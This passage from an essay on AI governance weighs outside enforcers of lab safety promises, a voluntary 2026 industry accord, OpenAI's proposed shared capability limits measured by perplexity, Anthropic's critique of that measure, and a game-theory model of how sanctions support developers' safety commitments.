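State attorneys general can also act as veto players. OpenAI negotiated its restructuring with those of California and Delaware and would have to go back to them to loosen the conditions. The negotiations show that attorneys general can act on a large transaction that needs their attention, but they would find it harder to notice that a safety team has slowly lost influence. Tallarita argued in 2024 that such officials are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. He would therefore give other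 outsiders both the legal power to enforce a company's mission and a strong reason to use it, though he admits that designing such a scheme may be impossible.

Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them, while an AI company that invites evaluators voluntarily can withdraw the invitation. Amodei accepts that companies' own efforts are not enough and wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed.

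The federal government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

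Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all while its members compete for market share and investment. Public regulation is the obvious alternative, but a government that regards AI as vital to its security may want speed just when caution matters most, as wartime treasuries have wanted low interest rates. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* observes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Congress could also override state laws such as SB 53. Outside enforcement is therefore revocable too, but the company would have to persuade others to revoke it.

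### Limits that the labs would share

If a company breaks its promises because its rivals made none, it might be more likely to keep a joint promise. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, suggests that a company promise to take a burdensome measure once it is assured that every other leading developer will do the same, and that it explain what assurance it would accept.

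OpenAI made a proposal of this kind in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first called for industry-wide limits, and a week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen over time, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Constantin points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

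Anthropic replied on 4 December through its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own record on this measure and offered to collaborate on shared ones. This was useful because labs rarely reveal such data. But he thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model after pretraining and ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A lab could game the measure, or stay under the limit and put more effort into the later stage.

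Central bankers ran into this problem when they used money-supply targets. Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who recounted the failure of those targets, holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. A limit based on several measures would be harder to game, but also harder for outsiders to check.

Even a perfect measure would need enforcement. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions saves money and moves 1.5 times as fast, but may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, the paper's numbers give these average payoffs per round.

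| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from being safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Payoff from being unsafe** | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, yet each gets 51 if both are safe and only 38.5 if both are unsafe. Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be safe. The rival or an outside institution can slow down a developer that breaks its promise, but a developer that refuses to promise faces no punishment. Refusing still brings little advantage, because developers willing to promise also race without precautions if the other refuses.

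In the simulation, developers tended to copy whoever did well. Where safety was best for the group but unattractive to individual developers, promises backed by effective sanctions greatly reduced unsafe behaviour. With weak sanctions, some developers promised to be safe and then cheated. The outcome depends on how much punishing a cheat slows the honest developer. Punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the honest developer by 0.3, its speed falls from 1 to 0.7 and it stays ahead. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops and the cheat wins.

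The model assumes that a developer knows when its partner has cheated, which makes promises look easier to enforce than they are. It also counts only the developers' own gains and losses. By that standard, recklessness is best for the group whenever the chance of disaster is below about one in three. That conclusion would be absurd if a disaster could kill people outside the race. The result about sanctions is more persuasive, because leaving out harm to outsiders does not make cheating any less attractive to the developer who cheats.

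It is unclear who could impose such sanctions on an AI lab. Rivals that agreed to slow each other down might break competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. A government that wanted to impose them could do so through fines or licences.

The European Central Bank's independence also rests on a joint commitment, but any one country can keep it in the treaty by refusing to agree to a change. With a voluntary limit on AI, one lab's refusal could be enough to persuade the others to abandon the limit.
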